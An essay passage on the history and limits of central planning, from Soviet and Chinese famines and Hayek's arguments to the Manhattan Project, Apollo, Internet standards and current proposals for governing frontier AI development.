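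Soviet planning did not closely resemble the planning board that Mises and Lange argued about. In 1929 Stalin purged Gosplan of specialists who wanted balanced plans. A planning official said at the time that his colleagues would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. Defenders of planning can fairly say that a government that punished specialists for their calculations did not test whether planning by calculation works. Anarchists can answer that a planning office with that much power will always tempt someone to do the same.

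### Kornai on shortage

In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), Kornai described the planned economy he knew from working in Hungary and explained its empty shops without relying on terror as a cause. Skidelsky (2007), in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, calls him the first critic of planning to write from concrete experience of it, and contrasts his emphasis on incentives with Hayek's emphasis on knowledge.

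Kornai argued that firms under socialism have a "soft budget constraint", meaning that the state will cover their losses. A manager whose ministry makes up the difference will pay 1,000 roubles for a spare boiler that saves only 600, which a private owner would not do, and will order a second in case the first doesn't arrive. When thousands of managers do this, no quantity of boilers is enough. Factories hoard because goods are scarce, which makes the shortages worse, and they use goods meant for shops in production.

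The archives mostly support this. When the industry minister Sergo Ordzhonikidze told producers and buyers of equipment to settle their orders directly at the end of 1932, the buyers tried to place hugely inflated orders. But Gregory and Harrison also found that rescues were not automatic. Managers had to lobby for them, and they pushed hard for higher prices, which they would not have done if money had been worthless.

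*János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* reverses the causation, treating soft budgets as a result of missing knowledge. This has some merit. If an office has invented the prices, a loss doesn't prove that a firm is wasteful, so closing it may be a mistake. But officials sometimes had good evidence of waste and still did nothing. Said describes how mathematicians using Kantorovich's methods identified cement works that were inefficient or too far from their customers, but the works stayed open for political reasons.

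### Growth and its measurement

The best evidence for planning comes from the 1930s, when Soviet industry grew while much of the capitalist world was in a slump. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) reports that between 1928 and 1940 output per head rose by 80 per cent, electricity production rose ninefold, and the share of the labour force in farming fell from 74 to 54 per cent. It estimates that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption up to 1940, and better off by 16 per cent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net loss is 1 per cent, not counting the repression. Such estimates depend heavily on a guess about how Russia would have grown otherwise.

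Later growth is also hard to measure. According to Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002), Soviet output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level by official figures, but 5.8 times by the American Central Intelligence Agency's estimates. Factories had reason to overstate their output, and they could hide price rises from planners by introducing "new" products. Estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level, mainly because experts disagreed about how much to deduct for poor quality and lack of choice.

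The slowdown is clearer. Soviet income per head grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1964 to 1973 and by less than 1 per cent a year for the rest of Leonid Brezhnev's rule, which ended in 1982. It was about half the west European level in both 1964 and 1973, and then fell further behind. The blog Nintil ranks the Soviet Union 61st of 148 economies for growth between 1950 and 1989. Another Nintil post shows that Soviet growth looks far better when measured from 1928, before the country had fully recovered from war and revolution.

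Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, finds that Russian output per head was about the world average in 1913, 40 to 50 per cent above it for much of the Cold War, and about average again in 2008. Russia was behind the richest countries throughout. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, in *New Russian Economic History*, reach a similar conclusion about Russia's long-run record, so planning can't fully explain the gap.

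Literacy and life expectancy, which output figures don't measure, also rose. Barely one in five women could read and write in 1897, compared with 98 per cent in 1959. Over the same period, life expectancy for newborn boys rose from under 30 years to over 60. But other countries made similar gains without central planning, and a forty-year-old Russian man in 1989 could expect to live no longer than one a century earlier.

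Harrison thinks Soviet rulers mainly wanted national power, and by that measure they succeeded. Soviet designers produced nuclear weapons and led the early space race. In these fields the leaders could see from work abroad what was possible, and they gave the projects priority for resources. Soviet planners had much less success with products that no foreign rival had already shown to be worth making, which supports Hayek's point that people have to discover what is worth making.

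### Two Germanies

Comparing similar countries makes the effects of planning easier to estimate. East and West Germany shared a language and a history, and had similar incomes before the war. By 1989 output per head in the East was probably about half the Western level or less.

But the East also paid much heavier reparations, in the form of dismantled factories and railway track, and received no Marshall aid. Nearly three million people had left by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The planners were responsible for some of that loss, since many people left because of how the East was run. Part of the income gap had opened by 1950, before the first five-year plan. The comparison is strong evidence that the Eastern system did worse, but it doesn't show that planning alone made incomes half as high as in the West.

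South Korea's economy far outgrew the communist North's, but the comparison is complicated because the South's government also wrote five-year plans, controlled the banks and set export targets for companies, and was a dictatorship for most of the period.

### The famines

At the end of 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms, partly because they were selling the state too little grain to pay for his industrial plans. The state could dictate how much land the farms sowed and what share of the harvest they handed over, but not how much grew. The sown area expanded, but yields collapsed, and the state took a larger share of the harvest. Peasants who took grain from their own fields risked execution. Gregory and Harrison put the famine deaths in 1932 and 1933 at 5.5 to 6.5 million. Officials sent food to people who could still work in the fields and withheld it from people in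 hospital with hunger.

Historians disagree about Stalin's intentions during the famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft think that the leaders blundered and then tried to limit the damage. Others think Stalin used the famine against Ukraine in particular, and cite an order of January 1933 that stopped starving peasants from leaving. Either way, the peasants could not make him change his policies.

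China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other on record. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. During Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 67 million from the villages, more than ever before.

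The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that deaths in China's Great Famine were highest in places that grew the most food per head. They blame quotas that the state fixed in advance. Suppose the state sets quotas that should leave everybody 250 kilograms of grain, and then the harvest is a fifth smaller than expected everywhere. The state still takes its full quota, so the whole shortfall comes out of the grain people keep, and it is largest per head where the state expected the most grain per head.

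| Kilograms per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 350 |
| State's quota | 250 | 100 |
| Actual harvest | 400 | 280 |
| Left to eat | 150 | 180 |

An honest planner could have made this mistake, since nobody knows the harvest in advance, but officials inflated their reports because they stood to gain by lying. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the Leap's failures. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against people who shared his doubts. The worst year of the famine followed, and from then on its main cause was this use of power.

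This fits Sen's finding that democracies with a free press do not have famines. Markets alone don't prevent them. About a million people died in the Irish famine between 1845 and 1852. Merchants exported food during those years, and the government in London, which few Irish people could vote for, did too little to help.

### Planning for war

Harrison quotes Lange, who in 1962, while advising Poland's communist government, called Soviet-style socialism a "war economy". Britain and the United States also planned their economies in wartime, with much more success than most governments have had with peacetime planning.

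From 1942 the British cabinet divided the country's workers among the armed forces and the main industries. The food ministry guaranteed everyone a small ration of basics such as butter and sugar. For tinned and dried foods, it gave people points to spend as they liked and raised the points price of whatever ran short, much as Lange's board would have raised prices in a shortage.

American planners at first examined requests for materials from thousands of separate firms and could not keep up with the paperwork. From 1943 they allocated only steel, copper and aluminium, mostly to large bodies such as the army and navy, which divided their shares among their contractors. The United States made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944.

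As Lippmann had argued before the war, planning is easier when someone else has set the goal. American planners could also draw on the millions who were out of work in 1940, so factories could expand without taking workers from one another. They could rely on private companies, which did most of the work for profit, using prices that markets had formed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that official figures exaggerate how well American civilians lived during the war, since people could not buy a new car at any price. Wartime planning shows that a free country can direct much of its economy toward one urgent purpose for a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about peacetime.

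### Scott on disastrous schemes

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, asked in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) why so many schemes to improve people's lives had gone terribly wrong. He thought the worst disasters combined four conditions:

1. Officials simplify nature and society so that they can count and control them, for example by imposing standard surnames or straight streets.
2. They have what Scott called a high-modernist faith that science can redesign every part of life.
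3. The state is authoritarian and ready to use force.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or colonial rule.

Every modern state simplifies to some degree, and Scott accepted that vaccination and pensions depend on it. In his mildest example, scientific forestry, German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first trees grew well, but later ones did badly because clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil.

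Scott's main African case was Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live in villages with schools, clinics and clean water. He first said that nobody would have to move, but in 1973 he made moving compulsory. Within about three years the government had moved at least five million people, and officials burned the houses of some who refused. They often put the new villages beside roads, where lorries and inspectors could reach them. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to protect the crops from animals, and the crowded land near the villages wore out. Food output fell, though drought also played a part. Far fewer people died than in the Soviet Union or China, partly because the government was less ruthless and many families went home.

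The farmers knew which plots stayed wet and when to plant each one. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for such practical knowledge. The economist Brad DeLong complained in a 1999 review that this was Hayek's argument and that Scott had given Hayek too little credit. The arguments are clearly similar, but Scott thought large companies flattened local differences too, and he later wrote a book in qualified praise of anarchism. He was defending people's control over their work, which a market can also take away.

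Scott chose disasters and looked for what they shared, so we can't tell from his four conditions how often schemes that meet them succeed. Soviet public health fits his account poorly. An authoritarian state with great faith in science campaigned against infections among people who could hardly object, and it saved a great many children. A likely reason is that germs behave much the same in every village, while soil and rainfall vary. If so, central schemes are safer when the same knowledge applies everywhere.

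### Does planning end in dictatorship?

Hayek warned in *The Road to Serfdom* that planning tends to end in dictatorship. He argued that when parliament can't agree on a plan, people start to want a leader who will act without it, and the plan then leaves his opponents without the means to oppose him. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, cites Milton Friedman's example of speech, which can't stay free when the government owns all the printing presses.

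The political scientist Herman Finer replied to Hayek within about a year. *Road to Reaction* (Finer, 1945) argued that the true alternative to dictatorship was "government fully responsible to the people", not competition. Finer blamed unplanned capitalism for the Depression, when American national income fell by 51 per cent and Germany's by 41 per cent. During the slump, Germans turned to men who were preparing a dictatorship, which suggests that economic collapse is at least as dangerous to democracy as planning. Finer also pointed out that private economic power corrupts, a danger he thought Hayek ignored. He was less fair to Hayek's proposals, since he hardly mentioned the social services and limits on working hours that Hayek accepted.

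Several democracies soon tested part of the forecast.

| Country | What the government did | What happened to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nationalised coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel between 1946 and 1951 | Labour lost the 1951 election and left office |
| France | Wrote investment plans from 1946 that guided private firms without binding them | Parties kept competing; the 1958 crisis was about Algeria |
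| India | Wrote five-year plans from 1951 and made private factories apply for licences | Regular elections, except under emergency rule in 1975–77, which voters then punished |
| Czechoslovakia | Nationalised most large industry in 1945 and began a two-year plan in 1947 | The Communists seized power in February 1948 |

Czechoslovakia comes closest to Hayek's fear that planning would lead a democracy into dictatorship, but the Communists there controlled the police and had Soviet backing, and either may have mattered more than the plan. In most countries with full central planning, the dictatorship came first. The Bolsheviks, for example, had banned their rivals years before the first five-year plan. There is therefore no clear case of a democracy that chose to plan everything and then lost its freedom, nor any case of one that kept it. Markets do not guarantee freedom either. Chile's military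 government freed prices and sold state firms after 1973 while it tortured its opponents.

Scholars also disagree about what Hayek was forecasting in *The Road to Serfdom*. Bruce Caldwell says the book was aimed only at full command planning. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail reply that Hayek later applied its arguments to the welfare state, and that those arguments must be wrong because welfare states have not become totalitarian. They add that if Caldwell is right, the book has little relevance to politics today. Makovi answers that Hayek's basic value was economic liberty, and that he valued democracy mainly as a way to protect it. On that view, a regulation can take away freedom even while elections continue.

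Hayek's own words support Makovi's reading well, but it turns a prediction, that planning tends to end in dictatorship, into a moral question about whether a price control reduces freedom. Hayek made the prediction harder to test in 1956, when he conceded that six years of Labour government had not produced a totalitarian state and said that the main danger was a slow change in people's character. In 1979 British voters elected a government that sold off most of the nationalised industries, so the change can't have gone very deep.

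The Labour economist Evan Durbin wrote in 1945 that planning, as most people used the word, was "a principle of administration and not an inflexible budget of production". Hayek's forecast that planning would destroy political freedom has proved wrong for planning of that kind. It remains plausible for a binding plan covering the whole economy, because opponents would depend on the state for their jobs, but it is untested.

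### Changing one thing at a time

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released about 1.5 million prisoners within three months and ended the mass terror while keeping central planning. The Soviet Union had no more great famines, but shortages and queues persisted until it collapsed. Unchecked power therefore explains the famines much better than it explains the shortages.

Hungary stopped giving its firms compulsory annual targets in 1968. Shops became better stocked, but ministries kept rescuing firms that lost money, and Kornai found that managers now bargained over subsidies and taxes as they once had over targets. This is evidence for his explanation, because soft budgets persisted after the compulsory targets ended.

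From the late 1970s China let farming families work their own plots and keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota, while the ruling party and the land stayed the same. The economist Justin Yifu Lin attributed almost half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change. This evidence doesn't show whether Hayek was right to emphasise knowledge or Kornai was right to emphasise incentives, because the reform gave families a reason to work harder and the freedom to use what they knew at the same time.

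No country has had the chance to keep a planned economy and change only the power of its rulers, which is the case that matters most to democratic planners. Czechoslovakia came near it in 1968, when reformers in the ruling party lifted censorship and proposed elected councils in state-owned factories. The Soviet Union invaded in August, but workers went on electing councils for some months, until the new leaders shut them down.

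## Who should set the aims of large technical projects?

Most governments no longer try to plan a whole economy, but states and large companies still run enormous technical projects. A few people choose the aim of a weapons or space programme that affects millions who had no part in the choice. Such projects differ in who chooses the aim, who can refuse to take part, and whether anyone can change the aim once work has begun.

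### Every specialist's plan

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek observed that specialists were among the keenest supporters of planning. An engineer or a doctor knows of many improvements that are possible but have not been made. Hayek thought people could achieve almost any one of these technical ideals quickly if they gave up everything else for it. Each specialist therefore supports planning, believing that the plan will put his own ideal first.

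Hayek added that everyone is a specialist to some degree. One person wants to preserve the old cottages in a valley, a health reformer wants to clear them because they are damp, and a motorist wants a wide road through the middle. All three need a plan to get what they want in full, so all three may vote for planning. But no plan can satisfy them all, and drawing one up reveals what he called "the concealed conflict between their aims".

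Hayek's example of a specialist's success was the German motorways, which many visitors admired in the 1930s. He had seen less traffic on them than on many minor English roads. He thought that such excellence in one field, far ahead of the rest of the economy, was a sign of wasted resources. A project's quality therefore doesn't prove that it was worth building, since the cement and labour could have made something else.

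Markets check specialists by making them find customers or investors. This works well for a new kind of bread oven, but less well when the buyers are satisfied and others are harmed, as with the smoke from a steel mill.

### Bernal, Polanyi and the jigsaw

Scientists debated the same question about their own work. The British physicist J. D. Bernal, a communist, argued for planned research in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He estimated that Britain spent only about 0.1 per cent of its national income on research, against 0.6 per cent in the United States and 0.8 per cent in the Soviet Union. He thought that Britain also wasted much of this money, because companies hid their results from one another, laboratories repeated work without knowing it, and a large share of government funding went on weapons.

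Bernal wanted far more money for research and wanted scientists to direct it toward food, health and better working conditions. Scientists would draw up the plan themselves, rather than have officials assign them problems. They would revise it often and leave room for research with no obvious use. His case is strongest for research that the people who need it can't pay for, since a company has little reason to look for a cure for a disease that affects only poor people.

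In Moscow in 1935, the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told Michael Polanyi that pure science would disappear under socialism because scientists would voluntarily turn to problems that helped the current five-year plan. Polanyi helped found the Society for Freedom in Science in 1940, and in *The Republic of Science* (1962) he explained how research could be orderly without a plan.

Michael Polanyi asked readers to imagine several people who must finish a huge jigsaw as fast as possible. If each takes a separate heap of pieces, hardly any will fit together. They do much better if they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece someone fits shows the others what they can try next. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the team to what one person can work out. Polanyi thought scientists worked like the people sharing one puzzle. They publish results, and others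 adjust, much as producers adjust to prices.

Somebody still has to judge whose work is good. Nobody understands all of science, but each scientist can judge work in their own field and neighbouring ones, and these overlapping areas together cover the whole. Polanyi concluded that authority in science exists "between scientists, not above them". Bakunin might have agreed, since he compared the opinions of several experts and let none of them command him.

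Polanyi also thought that planners couldn't know which research would prove useful. In January 1945 someone on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

The worst Soviet case supports Polanyi. In 1948 Stalin's government banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who promised quick increases in crop yields, and many geneticists lost their posts. Bernal defended Lysenko, although the ban broke Bernal's own rule that scientists should decide scientific questions. When one funder controls every laboratory, scientists it rejects have nowhere else to work.

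But peers make mistakes too. Leading scientists dismissed Polanyi's own 1914 theory of how gases stick to solids for decades before others showed that it was broadly right. His comparison of science to a jigsaw also assumes that everyone wants to complete the same picture. Taxpayers, who fund the research, may care more about malaria than about the origin of the Moon. In Polanyi's republic of science, each scientist chooses an aim and can change it next year. Colleagues can refuse to publish or fund the work, but the public can refuse only by cutting the budget.

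Most governments came to fund both research that scientists propose and programmes with a fixed purpose. Polanyi's argument is much stronger for the first kind, because a programme with a fixed purpose may need thousands of people to make parts that fit together.

### The atomic bomb

In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt approved an all-out effort to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. He limited discussion of policy to himself and five others. The aim was to stay ahead of Germany, which refugee physicists had warned him might build a bomb first.

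The Manhattan Project shows how much a planner can do with a single aim. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, an element that people had only just learned to make. Nobody knew which production method would work, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, built plants for several at once, which few private investors would have risked. One plant needed huge magnets, and because copper was short, the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind them. The choice was easy because winning the war came before almost everything else.

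The planners also revised their methods quickly. In the summer of 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that their plutonium would begin to react too soon in the simple design they had planned. Within weeks the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had reorganised the laboratory around a different design. The whole effort cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

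The aim of the Manhattan Project proved much harder to revise than its methods. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but hardly anyone followed him. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work sped up, with Japan as the target.

The German-born physicist James Franck had joined on one condition, that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. Their report argued as follows:

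1. The United States couldn't keep its lead for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts.
2. An arms race would be especially dangerous for a country with its people and industry crowded into cities.
3. Only an international agreement could prevent one, and agreement would depend on trust.
4. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so the government should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

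Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, so he left it with an assistant. Stimson's advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, then told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to the new president, Harry Truman, who didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

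The four physicists had a point, which Franck's committee had already conceded when it said it did not speak with authority on policy. The committee claimed only to know about a danger that few other citizens could know about. Its forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Giving the scientists a vote wouldn't have produced a clear answer either. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, after which Japan would get another chance to surrender. Another 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective.

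Secrecy did more than planning to keep the public from influencing the aim of the Manhattan Project. Congress paid for the project without knowing what it was, so nobody outside a small circle could object. After the war the scientists campaigned in public, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army.

### Why the moon was easier

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. Anyone would be able to tell whether the country had met this goal, and it did so eight years later, at a cost of roughly $25 billion.

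Americans began to ask why a country that could land people on the moon couldn't end the poverty of its inner cities. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson argued that the two problems differ in what people agree on, what they know and whose cooperation they need, and not simply in how much politicians care about them.

Everyone on the moon programme agreed on what counted as success, and the moon had no residents who might object. People who wanted to end urban poverty, however, disagreed about whether it came from bad schools, discrimination, a lack of jobs or the welfare system itself, and each diagnosis had its own specialists.

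Engineers also had strong theory and could test a part before relying on it. A rocket engine that runs well on a test stand in Mississippi will run well in Florida. But suppose a school in Detroit raises its reading scores with a new method, and officials order 500 other schools to copy it. If the gain came from two gifted teachers, most of the copies will fail, and the officials may never learn why. When Nelson returned to the subject in 2011, he stressed this unevenness in know-how, which money alone does little to correct.

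A directed programme can still reduce poverty when the remedy is simple. Congress raised old-age pensions sharply between 1969 and 1972, and the share of older Americans in poverty fell from about 25 per cent in 1970 to 15 per cent in 1975. One office can post cheques to a whole country, whereas improving a school depends on what teachers, parents and children do every day.

One danger of clear aims is that they attract support because they are achievable, whether or not they matter most. The US government, for example, funded a supersonic airliner, which gave engineers definite targets for speed and range, until Congress ended the funding in 1971 amid doubts about its cost and noise.

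Kennedy and Congress chose to go to the moon, and taxpayers had to pay for it. In most polls during the 1960s, more Americans thought the programme wasn't worth its cost than thought it was. The day before the launch in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy came to the launch site with mule-drawn wagons to protest that the country was neglecting hungry families. Thomas Paine, the head of the space agency, told him that he would call off the launch if doing so would solve the problems of poverty. Nelson's argument partly supports Paine, since cancelling a launch would not teach anyone to read, but Abernathy was talking about food, which money can buy.

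Because Apollo was a public programme, Congress could reconsider it every year. It cut the budget well before the first Moon landing, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned missions.

### Internet standards

The Internet began with an order from above but then grew largely without such orders. From 1969 the US Department of Defense paid universities and companies to link their computers. The researchers who worked out how the machines should exchange messages had no official power over one another, so they circulated their ideas as "Requests for Comments".

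Their successors meet in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has had open working groups since 1986. Anyone can join by subscribing to a mailing list. An engineer posts a draft, others criticise it and try to build what it describes, and the group publishes it once the chair finds "rough consensus". Pete Resnick, a long-standing participant, explained in a 2014 memo that rough consensus isn't a majority vote. A hundred supporters can't outvote five people with a sound technical objection, because the group has to answer it. If the group has a good answer, it can go ahead even though the five remain unhappy. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows them where to look for objections without producing a count.

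Nobody has to adopt the resulting standard, but a company that ignores it may find that its equipment doesn't work with everyone else's. During the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization developed an official rival to the Internet's standards, with support from many governments, and from 1990 the United States required its own agencies to buy products that followed it. The Internet's standards won anyway, largely because working versions already existed and cost little.

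The engineers could also overrule their own leaders. In 1992 a board of senior engineers proposed basing the next version of the Internet's addresses on the official rival. Participants rebelled at a meeting that summer, where the computer scientist David Clark described their creed as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting". The board backed down. Since then a committee has chosen the leaders, with its voting members drawn by lottery from volunteers who attend regularly.

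Command and public money played a large part in creating the Internet, although it looks like an example of Kropotkin's free agreement. In 1982 the Department of Defense ordered that every computer on its network be switched by 1 January 1983 to the standards that the Internet still uses. The network's managers twice briefly turned off the old system to show stragglers that they were serious. Public money also funded the main American research network until 1995.

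Voluntary adoption is slow when each network gains little by moving first. The Internet's original addressing system has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement in 1995, but in 2020 only about a third of Google's users connected through it. An open process also doesn't guarantee that everyone affected has a say. Most participants work for companies that sell equipment or services, and few ordinary users can follow the mailing lists. This voluntary, open method suits technical standards because people want their machines to connect, and one person's refusal rarely harms anybody else.

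### AI companies choosing for themselves

A few companies decide how capable the most advanced AI systems become, how fast, and for what purposes. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future. This aim has the vagueness Hayek found in "the common good". An AI system that does a firm's accounts may empower the owner and put the bookkeeper out of work, and the phrase doesn't settle which of them counts for more.

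OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) may exceed human intelligence. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far AI should go beyond human intelligence, but didn't describe how society would make that decision.

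Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws that would require outside testing and delay the point at which AI systems can improve their successors without people. He also believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and push rivals to copy them. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model for research on better models until 14 days after its training.

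The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Dario Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing down to 50. Unimpressed, he changes the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic wrote its own rule and can drop it, whether or not Häggström is right about the danger.

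A company that slows down alone also risks losing its place to others. This is the same problem the ten neighbours had with the ditch, but with much higher stakes. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies made this point in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case people need time to deal with its risks.

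The AI workers had some advantages over Franck's committee. They published their statement, so anyone could read their reasons and press Congress to act. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories include senior executives of competing companies. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and did not say who should decide when to use them.

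People outside the companies have fewer ways to refuse. Customers can stop paying, and an engineer can resign as Rotblat did, but a bookkeeper whose job disappears, or a town whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack, has no such choice.

### What governments might do

Some people want the state to choose the aim. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks. But the features that made the Manhattan Project easy to plan are missing here. Everyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded, whereas experts still disagree about what would count as general intelligence. The bomb project also needed one product for one customer, while people want AI for thousands of purposes. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*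 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Others want governments to take over the existing AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not control something he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer argues against this kind of proposal in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks every big change in communications has led people to demand central control for the sake of safety or jobs. In a democracy, nationalisation would let voters influence the companies' aims through elections. It would also put the laws, the police and the strongest AI systems under the same government, which is close to what Bakunin feared from state engineers.

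The main proposals before Congress are more modest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
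| What would a release require? | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting safety standards that the government sets |
| Could officials limit the pace? | No specific power | No specific power | Yes, by capping the growth of capabilities or of the resources behind them |

Under all three, companies would still choose what to build, and officials would mainly decide what is forbidden. This is easier than choosing an aim, because people who disagree about what AI is for may well agree that it shouldn't break into hospitals. Popper likewise expected people to agree about evils sooner than about ideals. The limit on pace goes further, because it slows useful systems as well as harmful ones, and somebody has to weigh a delayed medicine against a reduced risk.

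The bills' supporters also argue about who may hold this power. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The current proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. The country would then have several centres of decision, and a state could correct federal rules if they were too lenient.

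In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies Hayek's argument to laws of this kind. He argues that legislators can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to write detailed rules for a new technology. He says that large companies, which have that knowledge, will shape the rules in their own favour, and that the rules will be out of date before anyone can change them. He prefers old general laws against fraud and injury, which judges can extend case by case.

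His warning about capture is fair, since a regulator will need technical advice and the companies employ most of the experts. Delay also counts against the SAFE AI Act, as most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed. That works for a faulty lift, but it would be little use if a company lost control of a system that could spread beyond the company.

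Evaluators inside the companies might narrow the gap in knowledge. But Gogoll argues that colleagues often discount a software developer's ethical concerns because they consider her an expert only on the code. Evaluators who ask developers about test scores but not about their concerns would make the same mistake.

### Asking the public

Companies have also consulted outsiders. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe how they kept the statements with broad support and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one that followed the company's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

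The participants agreed on much but split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the researchers left that question out of the rules. This was reasonable for a chatbot, but it means they settled the easier questions and not the one that planners and their critics care most about. The company also chose the participants, the voting method and the level of support a statement needed, and participants could not vote against building the model.

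Companies use people's judgments more routinely when they train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program learns to score answers as they would, and the company trains the chatbot to get high scores. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, when raters disagree, this method amounts to a points system like the one in which hospitals competed with railways. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her, and 100 raters compare three answers.

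| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Tell her to see a lawyer | Explain the law and suggest a lawyer | Give a definite yes or no |
| 45 | Explain the law and suggest a lawyer | Give a definite yes or no | Tell her to see a lawyer |

If each rater compares every pair, explaining the law wins 145 comparisons, sending her to a lawyer wins 110, and the definite answer wins 45. The chatbot learns to explain the law, although 55 of the 100 raters would rather it sent her to a lawyer. If the company had left out the definite answer, which nobody put first, sending her to a lawyer would have won by 55 to 45. So whoever picks the answers to compare can change the result without changing anyone's opinion.

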